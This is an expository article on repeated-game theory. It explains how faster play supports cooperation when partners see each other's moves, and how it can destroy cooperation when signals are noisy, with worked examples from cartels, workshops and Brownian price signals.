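# How the Speed of Interaction Affects Cooperation When Signals Are Noisy

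## Repeated cooperation, patience and the speed of play

People, firms and governments that expect to deal with one another again can often cooperate without a court or an enforceable contract, because anyone who cheats today risks losing the gains from later dealings. Game theorists study such relationships as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can base each choice on what has happened so far. Cooperation in these games depends a good deal on the speed of play, meaning how often the players can change what they are doing. Quick reactions support cooperation when each partner sees exactly what the other does, because a cheater has little time to profit before the other responds. But when the partners see only noisy evidence of each other's conduct, quick reactions can undermine cooperation, and two partners who can respond within milliseconds may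 cooperate less well than two who meet once a month.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) was the first paper to show that speed can harm cooperation in this way. Most of the older theory used a single number, the discount factor, for both patience and speed, which is enough as long as the players see each other's moves. That theory is short enough to derive in full.

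### A prisoner's dilemma in real time

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose between cooperating and defecting. Each does better by defecting whatever the other chooses, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Take two producers who have agreed to hold back output so as to keep their price high: to cooperate is to keep to the agreement, to defect is to sell more on the quiet. (Cooperation in this sense need not be good for anybody else. Much of the literature concerns cartels, whose customers pay for it.) In the notation of Pearce and colleagues, a player's payoff per unit of time is:

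| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | π | −b |
| Player defects | π + g | 0 |

The model sets the payoff from mutual defection to 0, and each player earns π from mutual cooperation. A player who cheats on a cooperating partner earns π + g, and the partner loses b. The amounts π, g and b are all positive, and g − b is smaller than π, so the two earn more in total by cooperating than by letting one cheat the other. If the producers met only once, each would defect, because defecting earns g more when the partner cooperates and avoids losing b when the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the equilibrium of a single encounter, called the static equilibrium, and its payoff of 0 is the benchmark for "no cooperation".

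In the repeated version, each player picks an action, keeps it for a period of real time Δ, such as a month or a second, and may then pick again. Faster play means a smaller Δ. Because π, g and b are rates, an hour of mutual cooperation is worth the same whether the players can move once or a thousand times in that hour. *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) adopts this convention and extends it to information, so that an hour brings the same stream of evidence at any speed of play. Fast and slow partners can then be compared fairly, since they differ only in how often they can react.

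Players also give less weight to payoffs that lie further off. The discount rate r measures how fast the value of a future payoff falls per unit of real time. At r = 0.1 a year, a payoff due in one year counts for e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, of the same payoff today. A patient player has a low r. (A constant risk that the relationship breaks off works in the same way and simply adds to r.) The discount factor δ is the weight on the next period's payoff:

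δ = e^(−rΔ)

It approaches 1 when r falls, and equally when Δ falls.

### Partners who see every move

Suppose that at the end of each period each player learns exactly what the other did. The simplest way to use that knowledge is a trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit James Friedman with the result that this kind of threat can support any outcome that every player prefers to the static equilibrium, if the players discount the future little enough.

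How little is enough follows from comparing two streams of payoffs. A player who keeps to the trigger strategy, with a partner who does the same, earns π for ever, and that stream is worth π/r today. A player who cheats at the start of a period earns π + g until the period ends and 0 afterwards, because from then on both defect. A flow of π + g that lasts for a time Δ is worth (π + g)(1 − e^(−rΔ))/r. Multiplying both values by r, cheating does not pay if

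(π + g)(1 − e^(−rΔ)) ≤ π

which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(π + g), or

rΔ ≤ ln(1 + π/g).

The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. A player who always defects can never earn less than 0, so no punishment can be harsher than permanent defection. If that threat can't keep both players cooperating in every period, no other threat can. For some payoffs, the players could still sustain a looser arrangement below the threshold, such as taking turns defecting, but they could not both cooperate in every period.

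With π = g = 1 and r = 0.1 a year, the condition becomes 0.1 × Δ ≤ ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and cooperation holds for any period up to about 6.9 years. Both sides of the inequality at several speeds are:

| Period length Δ | Value of cheating, (π + g)(1 − e^(−rΔ)) | Value of cooperating, π | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.017 | 1 | yes |
| 1 year | 0.19 | 1 | yes |
| 5 years | 0.79 | 1 | yes |
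| 6.93 years | 1.00 | 1 | just |
| 10 years | 1.26 | 1 | no |

The threshold is δ = 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. The players defect in every period of every equilibrium when δ is below one half, but many other equilibria appear at once when it reaches one half, including the trigger strategy.

A bigger temptation requires faster play, but the periods can still be long. If g is ten times π (with b large enough for mutual cooperation to remain the best joint outcome), the longest period that sustains cooperation is a little over eleven months. If g is a hundred times π, it is 36 days. For partners who can react within a millisecond, the inequality would hold even if g were about three hundred billion times π. The cooperative side of the inequality does not depend on Δ, while the value of cheating shrinks towards zero as Δ does, so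 faster play can only make cooperation easier to sustain between partners who see every move.

The condition depends on the rate r and the period Δ only through their product. Partners who move once a month and discount at 10 per cent a year therefore face the same incentives as partners who move once a year and discount at 0.83 per cent. This equivalence also holds for strategies other than trigger strategies. When the players see all moves, the payoffs and δ fully describe the game, so any pattern of behaviour that is an equilibrium for the monthly pair is also an equilibrium for the yearly pair.

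A delay in reporting has the same effect again. Let the players move every Δ but learn of each other's moves only in batches, once every T periods, where T is the reporting lag. A player who starts to cheat at the beginning of a batch can go on for a time TΔ before anyone answers, and the condition turns into

rTΔ ≤ ln(1 + π/g).

With monthly moves and the numbers used above, the partners can tolerate a lag of up to 83 months. A twelve-month lag harms cooperation as much as a period twelve times as long or a discount rate twelve times as high. Pearce and colleagues state that a lower interest rate, a shorter period and a shorter reporting lag are equivalent in games with perfect monitoring in general. Theorists could therefore treat "fast" and "patient" as one property and write δ for both.

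The threshold for the prisoner's dilemma is an instance of the folk theorem, a family of results that game theorists knew informally before anyone published a proof. Fudenberg and Maskin prove a version for two players. A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold that player down. If the game can produce a pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than their reservation values, then some perfect equilibrium of the repeated game yields that pair, provided the players discount the future little enough. An equilibrium is "perfect" if no player gains by departing from it after any history, including one that calls for a player to punish the other. In the prisoner's dilemma the reservation value is 0, so sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of positive payoffs in equilibrium. The theorem does not predict that they will do so,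 since permanent defection is also an equilibrium. It also requires that there be no known last period, because in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end, players who reason backwards from that end defect throughout.

Theorists usually state such results for a δ "close to 1" without asking why it is close, and competition authorities have reasoned in a similar way about software. After a 2017 OECD discussion on whether pricing algorithms make collusion easier, the secretariat's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) reported a concern that algorithms make markets more transparent and let firms interact more often, so that they can spot price cuts and retaliate very fast. It added that the direction and size of the overall effect on collusion were not yet clear. The concern combines better monitoring with faster responses, and the condition derived above supports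 it only where monitoring is already perfect. That condition does not show whether faster responses help firms that monitor each other poorly. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) treats the idea that quick information and quick responses favour collusion as a natural first guess, correct under perfect monitoring but not always under noise.

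### Price wars without a cheater

Players often cannot see what the others do. Under imperfect monitoring, they instead see a noisy signal whose distribution depends on their actions, and they must use it to decide whether to punish. Green and Porter (1984) give the classic model of cooperation under these conditions in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, where they study how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain.

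In their model, several firms sell the same good, and each privately decides how much to produce. All of them see the market price, which is the price the total output would normally fetch multiplied by a random demand shock that nobody observes. A low price may therefore mean that some firm overproduced or only that demand was weak. The firms settle on restricted outputs and a trigger price, and they keep to those outputs until the market price falls below the trigger. They then produce their static equilibrium outputs for a fixed number of periods, regardless of the price, before they return to the restricted outputs.

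A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more today but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. It has no reason to cheat when the added risk of a price war, multiplied by what the war would cost it, offsets the extra profit. Economists call such strategies a public perfect equilibrium because they depend only on signals that everyone sees, and no one gains by deviating from them after any history of those signals.

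Price wars sometimes break out although nobody has cheated, because demand can be weak on its own. In Green and Porter's equilibrium, no firm ever cheats, and all the firms know it. Each can work out that the others had nothing to gain from overproducing, so when the price collapses they learn something about demand and nothing about one another. They still fight because each firm's output during a war is the best reply to the output of the others, and a firm that held back alone would only hurt itself. If the firms habitually forgave low prices, overproduction would carry no risk, and restraint would no longer be profitable in normal times either.

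When partners can see each other's moves, they never have to carry out the threat of permanent defection, but when signals are noisy, a bad season triggers punishment even if nobody has defected. Green and Porter give the example of a hypothetical industry in which a trade association circulates prices weekly, the price falls below the trigger in any week of collusion with probability 0.025, and a price war lasts ten weeks. Collusion then lasts 40 weeks on average between wars, so the firms have about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time fighting. If they discount little over a year, they lose roughly a fifth of the gains from collusion to wars that nobody provoked.

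Under the same noise, a permanent punishment would be ruinous. Write v for a firm's weekly gain from collusion, F for the probability of 0.025, and V for the value of being in a collusive spell that will never resume once it ends. Then V = v + δ(1 − F)V, and the firm keeps a share

(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δF)

of what uninterrupted collusion would be worth. With weekly periods and r = 0.1 a year, that share is about 7 per cent, against about 80 per cent with ten-week wars. The longer threat does deter more, so a cartel that used it could afford a lower trigger price and would sound the alarm less often. Severity and frequency trade off against each other, and under perfect monitoring there was no such trade-off to make.

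The same figures can be used to estimate how strong the evidence of cheating must be. A ten-week war costs a firm about 8v, because it loses ten weeks of gains but later wars would have taken a fifth of those anyway. A firm that can gain an additional v by cheating for one week will therefore hold back only if cheating raises the probability of war by at least 12.5 percentage points, from 2.5 to 15 per cent. This means low prices must be six times as frequent after a week of cheating as after an honest week. A cartel with a weaker price signal has to fight longer wars or restrain output less, so that there is less to gain by cheating. Green and Porter note, from Porter's companion work, that firms in the best attainable scheme generally don't cut output all the way to the monopoly level, because they give up some profit in normal times in exchange for rarer or shorter wars.

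In Green and Porter's model, sudden price collapses help sustain a cartel. Observers had usually taken them as a sign that the cartel was breaking up, and some had argued that such markets needed no intervention. Green and Porter's main historical case is American rail freight in the 1880s, for which Porter's statistical estimates were close to the figures in the weekly example. The fit is only suggestive. Green and Porter call their assumptions quite restrictive and claim only presumptive evidence, and Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that the railroad cartel also collected data on its members' individual market shares, which gave it more information than a common price alone.

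That extra information changes the kind of punishment the partners can use. A false alarm (a type I error) is a punishment that starts even though nobody cheated. In Green and Porter's equilibrium, every price war is a false alarm.

Value burning means punishing in a way that lowers the players' total payoff. In a price war, for example, no firm gains what another loses, so each false alarm leaves the group poorer.

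One way to punish a player is to transfer some of that player's future payoff to another player. Even if a false alarm triggers the punishment, the players' total payoff stays the same.

Transfers seem to be the better instrument, but they require some idea of whom to punish. Members of a cartel with a single market price have no such idea, because overproduction by any firm lowers the price in the same way. Green and Porter therefore rule out any scheme that singles out a suspect. The producers of lysine, an amino acid, ran into this problem. Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount from published histories that the cartel first set a target price and watched the market, but this failed as members quarreled over who was to blame for low prices. The members then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, and a company that had sold more than its allotment had to buy lysine from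 those that had sold less than theirs. These purchases transferred money from the overseller to the other members, whereas a price war would have reduced every member's profits.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) formalizes this requirement in a theorem. Its central condition is that the game has action profiles from which deviations by different players always produce different distributions of signals. When conditions of this kind hold, the folk theorem still applies despite the noise, and players who are patient enough can reach any feasible payoffs above their reservation values.

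The 1994 theorem takes the distribution of signals in a period as given and lets δ approach 1, which describes players becoming more patient. Players who speed up also bring δ closer to 1, but they shorten the period in which evidence can arrive. If the firms in the weekly example received prices daily and could respond daily, a cheater would have a seventh of the time to profit before the others could answer, exactly as under perfect monitoring. But if the firms judged each day's price by itself, they would be deciding whether to start a price war on much weaker evidence than a week of prices provides. The discount rate plays the same role as before, but the period length now affects both the temptation to cheat and the quality of the evidence. It therefore matters whether δ is close to 1 because the players are patient or because they are fast. Whether speed is still as good as patience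 depends on whether the smaller temptation in a shorter period makes up for the poorer evidence.

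## What it costs to punish on uncertain evidence

In the prisoner's dilemma described above, shorter periods reduce the temptation to defect but also give players poorer evidence. Pearce and colleagues find that which effect is stronger depends on the kind of evidence the players see. In some cases, fast play makes cooperation impossible, however patient the players are.

In this example, two partners run a workshop and share its profits. Each can work hard (cooperate) or shirk (defect), and neither sees how hard the other works. At the end of each period both see the same noisy signal, such as the number of customer complaints. The payoffs π, g and b are as before. The model is restricted to symmetric play, in which both partners choose the same action after every history of signals, so the only way to punish is for both to shirk.

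### The price of deterrence

Let v be the highest average payoff per unit of time that any symmetric equilibrium can give each partner. Uninterrupted cooperation would give each partner π, and permanent shirking gives 0. In the best equilibrium, the partners begin by cooperating. Whatever signal they then see, their play in the rest of the game is also a symmetric equilibrium, with a payoff between 0 and v.

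The partners can produce any value from 0 to v by tossing a coin that both can see, with odds that depend on the signal. If it lands heads, they carry on as before, which is worth v. If it lands tails, they shirk forever, which is worth 0. A price war of fixed length, like those in Green and Porter's cartel, gives the same incentives as a small chance of a permanent war. More generally, any plan, however complex and however long the record it uses, gives the same incentives today as a plan that sets one probability of permanent punishment for each signal.

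Write P for the overall probability that a period ends in punishment when both partners cooperate, and Q for the same probability when one of them cheats. Cooperation is then worth

v = (1 − δ)π + δ(1 − P)v

because the partners earn π for one period and keep the value v afterwards unless a false alarm ends it. Cheating for one period does not pay if

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(Q − P)v.

The left side is the gain from one period of cheating. The right side is the added risk of punishment multiplied by the value the punishment destroys.

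In the best equilibrium the two sides are equal. If the threat were stronger than necessary, the partners could lower all the punishment probabilities in the same proportion, suffer fewer false alarms and still deter cheating. Equality means that δv/(1 − δ) = g/(Q − P). The value equation rearranges to v = π − P × δv/(1 − δ), and substituting one into the other gives

v = π − gP/(Q − P) = π − g/(l − 1),

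where l = Q/P is the likelihood ratio, the number of times likelier a punishment is after cheating than after honest play.

Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, but false alarms still trigger punishment, and each partner loses g/(l − 1) on average. The loss grows with the temptation g, because deterring a bigger temptation takes a bigger threat, and noisy evidence means the threat is sometimes carried out against honest partners. The loss also grows as the test for cheating gets weaker. If punishment is 11 times as likely after cheating as after honest play (l = 11), the loss is a tenth of g. If it is only twice as likely (l = 2), the loss equals g, which wipes out the gain from cooperation when g is at least as large as π.

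In the weekly cartel described earlier, firms could double their gains by cheating, so g = π, and price wars had to be six times as frequent after cheating as after honest play. The formula then gives v = π − π/5, or 80 per cent of full collusion, which matches the fifth of the time that the firms spent at war. Under perfect monitoring, P = 0 and Q = 1, so deterrence costs nothing and the condition on cheating is again δ ≥ g/(π + g).

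The punishment rule is in effect a statistical test of whether a partner has cheated. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea directly, using modern sequential tests to build cooperative strategies for sufficiently patient players.

### What patience can and cannot do

The discount rate r does not appear in the formula for v. It matters for a different reason, which is that the partners need a large enough threat to use a given test at all. Rearranging the two equations shows how often they must punish when both are honest:

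P = (1 − δ)g / (δ(l − 1)v).

Suppose that an inspector's report on the workshop is bad with probability 0.1 when both partners work and 0.3 when one of them shirks. Then l = 3, and with π = 1 and g = 0.5 the best payoff is 0.75. The partners need a δ of at least about 0.77, and at that value every bad report must lead to permanent shirking. They need to punish only 37 per cent of bad reports at δ = 0.9, and about 3.4 per cent at δ = 0.99. More patient partners lose more from a breakdown, so they can punish less often. The larger loss offsets the lower frequency, so the payoff is 0.75 in all three cases.

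Patience can raise the payoff if some signals are stronger evidence of cheating than others. Suppose now that the partners learn how many complaints arrived in a year. Complaints are a Poisson signal, which means they arrive as separate events, at rate λC when both partners cooperate and λD when one cheats. At rate λ, the probability of exactly k complaints in a period of length Δ is e^(−λΔ)(λΔ)^k/k!. Complaints are bad news because cheating makes them more frequent. Let λC be one a year and λD three.

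The partners can choose how many complaints in a year count as an alarm. For each rule, the table below shows the payoff when the partners punish just often enough to deter cheating, and the highest discount rate at which the rule can deter it.

| Complaints needed in a year | Chance if both cooperate | Chance if one cheats | Likelihood ratio l | Payoff v | Highest workable r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
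| 3 or more | 0.080 | 0.58 | 7.2 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 4 or more | 0.019 | 0.35 | 19 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 5 or more | 0.0037 | 0.18 | 50 | 0.990 | 0.31 |
| 6 or more | 0.00059 | 0.084 | 141 | 0.996 | 0.15 |
| 7 or more | 0.000083 | 0.034 | 403 | 0.999 | 0.065 |

A strict test seldom punishes an honest pair, but it also misses most cheaters, so it deters cheating only if the punishment is severe. The most severe punishment available is the loss of all future cooperation, and that loss grows relative to one period's gain from cheating as r falls. A lower r therefore allows larger punishments, which in turn allow stricter tests with fewer false alarms.

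The number of complaints has no upper limit, and exactly k complaints are (λD/λC)^k × e^(−(λD−λC)Δ) times as likely after cheating as after honest play. This likelihood ratio grows without bound as k rises, so with annual periods, partners who care enough about the future can come as close as they like to the full payoff π. Greater patience doesn't make any particular signal stronger evidence of cheating, so with only two possible inspection reports, the payoff stays at 0.75 however low r falls. *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) points out more generally that if the number of possible signals is finite, the best equilibrium of this type stays a fixed distance below full cooperation at every δ.

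### Bad news in short periods

If r stays at 0.1 a year while the partners see and respond to complaints increasingly often, the complaints still arrive at the same rates. Wolitzky (2024) sums up the difficulty in the lecture notes *Topics in Repeated Games*: as Δ shrinks, there is little discounting between updates, but also little information.

In a short period, the probability of one complaint is about λΔ, and the probability of two or more is about (λΔ)²/2. If the partners move once a day, an honest workshop receives one complaint on about one day in 365 and two on about one day in 267,000. As periods get shorter, the probability of two complaints shrinks like Δ², while the gain from cheating, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain, shrinks only like Δ. The punishment can never exceed the whole value of the relationship, so an event whose probability shrinks like Δ² cannot deter cheating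 in very short periods, however incriminating it would be.

Shorter periods remove the strict tests that made patience so valuable. With annual periods, the partners could wait for six complaints before punishing anybody. When the period length Δ is small enough, almost every period contains at most one complaint, so the only useful rule is to punish a single complaint with some probability α.

Under that rule P is close to αλCΔ and Q is close to αλDΔ, so the likelihood ratio is λD/λC for any α. As Δ approaches 0, the best payoff approaches

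v = π − g/(λD/λC − 1).

The partners also need a sufficient threat. Cheating for a short time Δ gains gΔ and raises the probability of a breakdown by α(λD − λC)Δ, and a breakdown destroys a stream worth v/r. Since α cannot exceed 1, cheating does not pay only if rg ≤ (λD − λC)v. Substituting the limit payoff for v gives the condition

g ≤ (λD − λC)π/(r + λC).

With π = 1, g = 0.5, r = 0.1, λC = 1 and λD = 3, the right side is about 1.82, so the condition holds by a wide margin. The limit payoff is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

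The partners reach it by ending the relationship with probability 1/30 after each complaint. Complaints arrive once a year when both are honest, so cooperation lasts thirty years on average before a false alarm ends it. Cheating triples the rate of complaints, which raises the risk of a breakdown by 1/15 a year. The relationship is worth 0.75/0.1 = 7.5, so the cheater's expected loss from this added risk is 7.5/15 = 0.5 a year, which equals the gain from cheating.

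At r = 0.01, the partners need to end the relationship after only one complaint in three hundred, but the payoff is still 0.75. More patience doesn't help beyond this point because the partners have no stricter test to use. With annual periods and r = 0.1, the same partners could earn 0.997.

### Good news in short periods

Some signals become less frequent when a player cheats. For example, two researchers who share a laboratory may judge each other's effort by how often the laboratory makes a discovery. Discoveries are good news, so their absence is the evidence of shirking. Suppose the laboratory makes three discoveries a year when both researchers work and one a year when either shirks, so that λC = 3 and λD = 1.

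The most incriminating signal in any period is that nothing happened. Its probability is e^(−λCΔ) if both cooperate and e^(−λDΔ) if one cheats, so the highest available likelihood ratio is

l = e^((λC − λD)Δ) = e^(2Δ).

A year without a discovery is about 7.4 times as likely when one researcher shirks as when neither does. No other result is stronger evidence of shirking, so the most that very patient researchers can earn when they choose once a year whether to shirk is 1 − 0.5/(e² − 1), or about 0.92.

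A day without a discovery is weak evidence of shirking. It happens on 99.2 per cent of days when both researchers work and on 99.7 per cent when one shirks, so the likelihood ratio is 1.0055. At that ratio, deterring shirking would lose the researchers 0.5/0.0055, or about 91 times the payoff from full cooperation. They could punish each empty day less severely, but they would then have to punish on more days to deter shirking equally well.

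The formula gives a payoff above 0 only if g/(l − 1) is less than π. With these numbers, e^(2Δ) must exceed 1.5, so Δ must exceed ln(1.5)/2, which is about 0.20 years or 74 days. If the researchers can respond faster than this, both shirk in every symmetric equilibrium. This limit does not depend on r, so cooperation remains impossible even if they are more patient. At r = 0.1, the threat must also be large enough, and cooperation already fails once Δ falls below about 76 days.

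Researchers who move daily cannot avoid the problem by looking back over a whole quarter before they judge each other. The derivation covers such plans too, since it allows the punishment to depend on the entire record. Suppose the researchers agree to stop cooperating if a quarter passes without a discovery. If they make one in the first week, both can shirk until the next quarter begins without triggering the punishment. To prevent this, they would need to remain unaware of the early results, which is why Pearce and colleagues treat the reporting lag separately from the period length.

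The table below compares the best symmetric payoff in the workshop and the laboratory at several speeds, for π = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.1 a year. A payoff of 0 means no cooperation.

| Period length Δ | Workshop judged by complaints (λC = 1, λD = 3) | Laboratory judged by discoveries (λC = 3, λD = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.997 | 0.92 |
| 6 months | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 3 months | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 1 month | 0.95 | 0 |
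| 1 week | 0.94 | 0 |
| 1 day | 0.78 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 0.75 | 0 |

The payoff in the workshop drops most as moves go from weekly to daily. When periods last about five days or more, the partners can deter cheating by punishing only when two or more complaints arrive in the same period. In shorter periods, double complaints are too rare to deter cheating, so the partners must also punish some single complaints, which honest partners receive much more often than double ones.

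Fudenberg and Levine derive the same payoff formula in a different setting, where one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once. The setting is close to the symmetric partnership because nobody can punish one player by rewarding another. They show that some cooperation survives very short periods only under two conditions:

- The extra probability of punishment that cheating brings must stay proportional to Δ, as the gain from cheating does.
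- The extra probability, divided by the probability of a false alarm, must stay above g/π. This quotient is l − 1.

Punishing a single complaint can meet both conditions. In the workshop, punishing only double complaints gives a likelihood ratio near 9, but the extra probability shrinks in proportion to Δ² and becomes too small to deter anyone. In the laboratory, punishing silence makes the extra probability proportional to Δ, but honest researchers have almost as many silent days as cheats, so l − 1 falls to 0.

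### When patience and speed have opposite effects

Lowering r and lowering Δ have the same effect under perfect monitoring, but they can have opposite effects when signals are noisy. Pearce and colleagues show a case in which the partners approach full cooperation as r falls with Δ fixed, but lose all cooperation as Δ falls with r fixed.

In a workshop with a weaker signal, honest partners still receive one complaint a year, but cheating raises the rate only to 1.4. With annual periods, the best payoff is 0.72 at r = 0.05, 0.84 at r = 0.01 and 0.92 at r = 0.001. It approaches 1 as r falls further because the partners can wait for more and more complaints before they punish.

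When periods are very short, partners have only single complaints as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4. The cost of deterrence would then be 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which is more than cooperation is worth. At r = 0.01, partners who could earn 0.84 with annual moves cannot cooperate at all if their periods are shorter than about eight days. A lower r would allow cooperation at somewhat shorter periods, but for any positive r, cooperation is impossible when periods are short enough.

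An analyst who knew only that δ was close to 1 could not predict how these partners would fare. In their 1988 working paper, Pearce and colleagues describe the loss of all incentives to cooperate as a reversal of the conclusion economists usually draw from the folk theorem. The theorem is still correct, but it does not cover players who raise δ by moving faster.

Faster play does not harm every pair of partners. If the partners in the original workshop, where cheating triples the rate of complaints, were very impatient, with r = 1, a payoff due in a year would count for only 37 per cent of one today. They could not cooperate with annual moves, because the punishment would come too late to deter anyone, but with very short periods they could earn 0.75. Pearce and colleagues state the general result that a lower interest rate always improves the possibilities for cooperation, while shorter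 periods always reduce them when the interest rate is small. Patient partners have little trouble making the threat large enough, so they gain little from a faster response and mostly lose evidence.

### What the model assumes

The loss from deterrence depends on the restriction to symmetric play, under which every punishment reduces the partners' combined payoff. If the partners could tell which of them had probably cheated, they could sometimes punish with a transfer from that partner to the other and avoid part of the loss.

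Pearce and colleagues also consider only pure strategies, in which no player randomizes between working and shirking. Randomizing can make cheating easier to detect, but it works only if each player is exactly indifferent between the two actions. The actions lead to different signals and thus different future payoffs, so whether a player is indifferent generally depends on the discount rate. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025), which studies strategies that remain in equilibrium across a range of high discount factors, finds that noisy public signals almost always rule out this kind of randomizing, except when players just repeat a static equilibrium. Partners who don't know each other's discount rate precisely would therefore have difficulty using randomized strategies.

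Each player has only two actions, so the partners cannot choose a milder form of cooperation with a smaller temptation to cheat, as Green and Porter's firms do when they restrict output less than a monopolist would. With more actions, partners who would lose too much by enforcing full effort might still sustain something better than shirking. But they would also have to deter every intermediate degree of cheating, each with its own gain and likelihood ratio.

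The signal is public, so the partners always agree on whether an alarm has occurred and when to start punishing. If each saw only a private signal, one might stop cooperating while the other saw no reason to. The evidence in the two examples also comes as separate events. If it were a continuous noisy drift (a Brownian signal), even the partial cooperation that survives in the workshop would disappear in the limit.

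Finally, the model assumes that information arrives at a fixed rate per unit of time. If the partners are honest, the workshop receives one complaint a year, whether they can change their effort once a year or once a second. This assumption is reasonable when the evidence comes from outside, as customer complaints do, and the partners just look at it more often. It is less reasonable when each action produces its own evidence, because partners who act more often would then have more evidence to judge each other by.

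## Why continuous noise defeats fast-moving partners

The partners in the workshop can keep part of their cooperation at any speed because complaints arrive as separate events. Many signals, such as a market price, instead move all the time, and each small movement gives almost no information about anyone's conduct. Theorists model these signals as Brownian motion, in which the players' actions set a steady drift that random fluctuations hide. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) show that fast play destroys cooperation altogether if partners have only a signal like this and it does not reveal which of them is responsible for a change.

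### Two firms that see only the price

Two firms sell the same product. Each privately chooses a rate of output, keeps it for a period Δ and then chooses again. Production costs nothing in the basic model, so a firm's profit is its output multiplied by the price. The expected price P(Q) depends only on total output Q and falls as Q rises. At the end of each period, both firms see that period's average price, which is P(Q) plus normally distributed noise with variance σ²/Δ. Halving the period doubles the variance, because the ups and downs have less time to cancel out. A year of prices therefore carries the same information however often the firms can act.

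In the paper's numerical example, P(Q) = 1 − Q, σ = 0.03 and Δ is in years. A monopolist would sell 1/2 at a price of 1/2, so two firms that shared the monopoly output would earn 0.125 each. In the static equilibrium, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111. The average price over a year has a standard deviation of 0.03, so the firms could hardly mistake a price of 1/3 for a price of 1/2. The average price over one day has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is more than the monopoly price.

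Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that collusion becomes impossible when three conditions hold together:

- Information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
- The firms can respond to new information quickly.
- The signal depends only on the firms' total output.

For any fixed discount rate r > 0, the highest total profit in any pure-strategy public perfect equilibrium approaches the static total as Δ approaches 0.

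### From one deviation to endless false alarms

The proof begins with symmetric play, in which the only punishment is a price war that hurts both firms. It assumes that a price war can push both firms' profits down to 0 for ever, the harshest possible threat, since a firm can always earn 0 by producing nothing. It also considers only one way of cheating, in which a firm produces whatever maximizes its current profit. Both assumptions favour collusion, so if collusion fails under them, it also fails under less favourable ones.

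As in the workshop, the gain from cheating for one period is proportional to the period's length, Δ, and the punishment cannot exceed the value of the relationship. To deter cheating, the firms need a rule under which cheating raises the probability of a price war by at least some fixed multiple of Δ.

Cheating lowers the expected price by a fixed amount d. The standard deviation of the average price over a period of length Δ is σ/√Δ, so the drop equals d√Δ/σ standard deviations. In the numerical example, if each firm is supposed to produce 1/4, the most profitable deviation is to produce 3/8, which lowers the expected price by 0.125. That is 4.2 standard deviations of the average price over a year, 0.22 over a day and 0.045 over an hour.

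The firms must decide which prices should trigger a price war. The lower the price, the more likely it is to have come from cheating rather than bad luck. The best rule is therefore to start a war whenever the average price falls below a cutoff. Any other rule that deters this deviation equally well would cost the firms at least as much in false alarms.

If the cutoff lies z standard deviations below the price the firms expect when both are honest, the probability of a false alarm is Φ(−z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z. Cheating shifts the distribution by a small distance, d√Δ/σ standard deviations, so it raises the probability of a war by about φ(z) × d√Δ/σ, where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal density at z. This increase must be proportional to Δ, so φ(z) must be proportional to √Δ.

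For large z, the false-alarm probability is roughly φ(z)/z. The cutoff z rises very slowly as Δ falls, about as fast as the square root of ln(1/Δ). The probability of a false alarm in each period therefore shrinks only a little faster than √Δ, while the number of periods per unit of time grows like 1/Δ. As a result, false alarms per unit of time increase without limit, almost as fast as 1/√Δ.

To see the size of the effect, let d equal σ and place the cutoff where the normal density equals √Δ. Cheating then adds about one price war per unit of time at every speed, so the deterrent stays roughly constant while the false alarms multiply:

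| Period length Δ | Cutoff z | False-alarm probability per period | False alarms per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.66 | 0.048 | 4.8 |
| 0.0001 | 2.72 | 0.0033 | 33 |
| 0.000001 | 3.46 | 0.00027 | 270 |

At the shortest period in the table, an honest pair would start a price war after 1/270 of a unit of time on average. Colluding for one period brings the firms an extra profit proportional to Δ, but the expected loss from a false alarm in that period is nearly proportional to √Δ. When Δ is small enough, the loss exceeds the extra profit. The firms can avoid this only by choosing outputs so close to the static ones that they have almost no temptation to cheat, but then they also gain almost nothing from colluding.

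Complaints in the workshop do not cause this problem, because honest partners face about the same number of false alarms per year no matter how short the periods are. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) use this comparison to explain why burning value can be worthwhile for partners after a sudden event but not after a continuous drift.

When the period is short, the firms cannot solve the problem by punishing only after an extremely low price. A normal distribution has no lower limit, so a low enough price can be arbitrarily strong evidence of cheating, but such prices are too rare. With hourly averages in the numerical example, even a price that is only twice as likely after cheating as after honest play lies almost 16 standard deviations below the mean. The chance of a price that low is less than 1 in 10^54. Since the firms can lose no more than the value of the relationship, the threat of punishment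 after such a price has practically no effect on what they do.

The rate √Δ comes from the Brownian model, but the collapse does not depend on that rate. Fudenberg and Levine prove this separately for their game with a single long-lived player, letting the standard deviation of a signal shrink like Δ^α while cheating changes its mean in proportion to Δ. The Brownian case is α = 1/2. Cooperation disappears in the limit for every α below 1, even when the evidence in each period fades much more slowly than in the Brownian case. If α is 1, cheating shifts the signal by the same number of standard deviations however short the period is, and patient players can get as close as they like to full cooperation.

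### Why the firms cannot shift the punishment onto one of them

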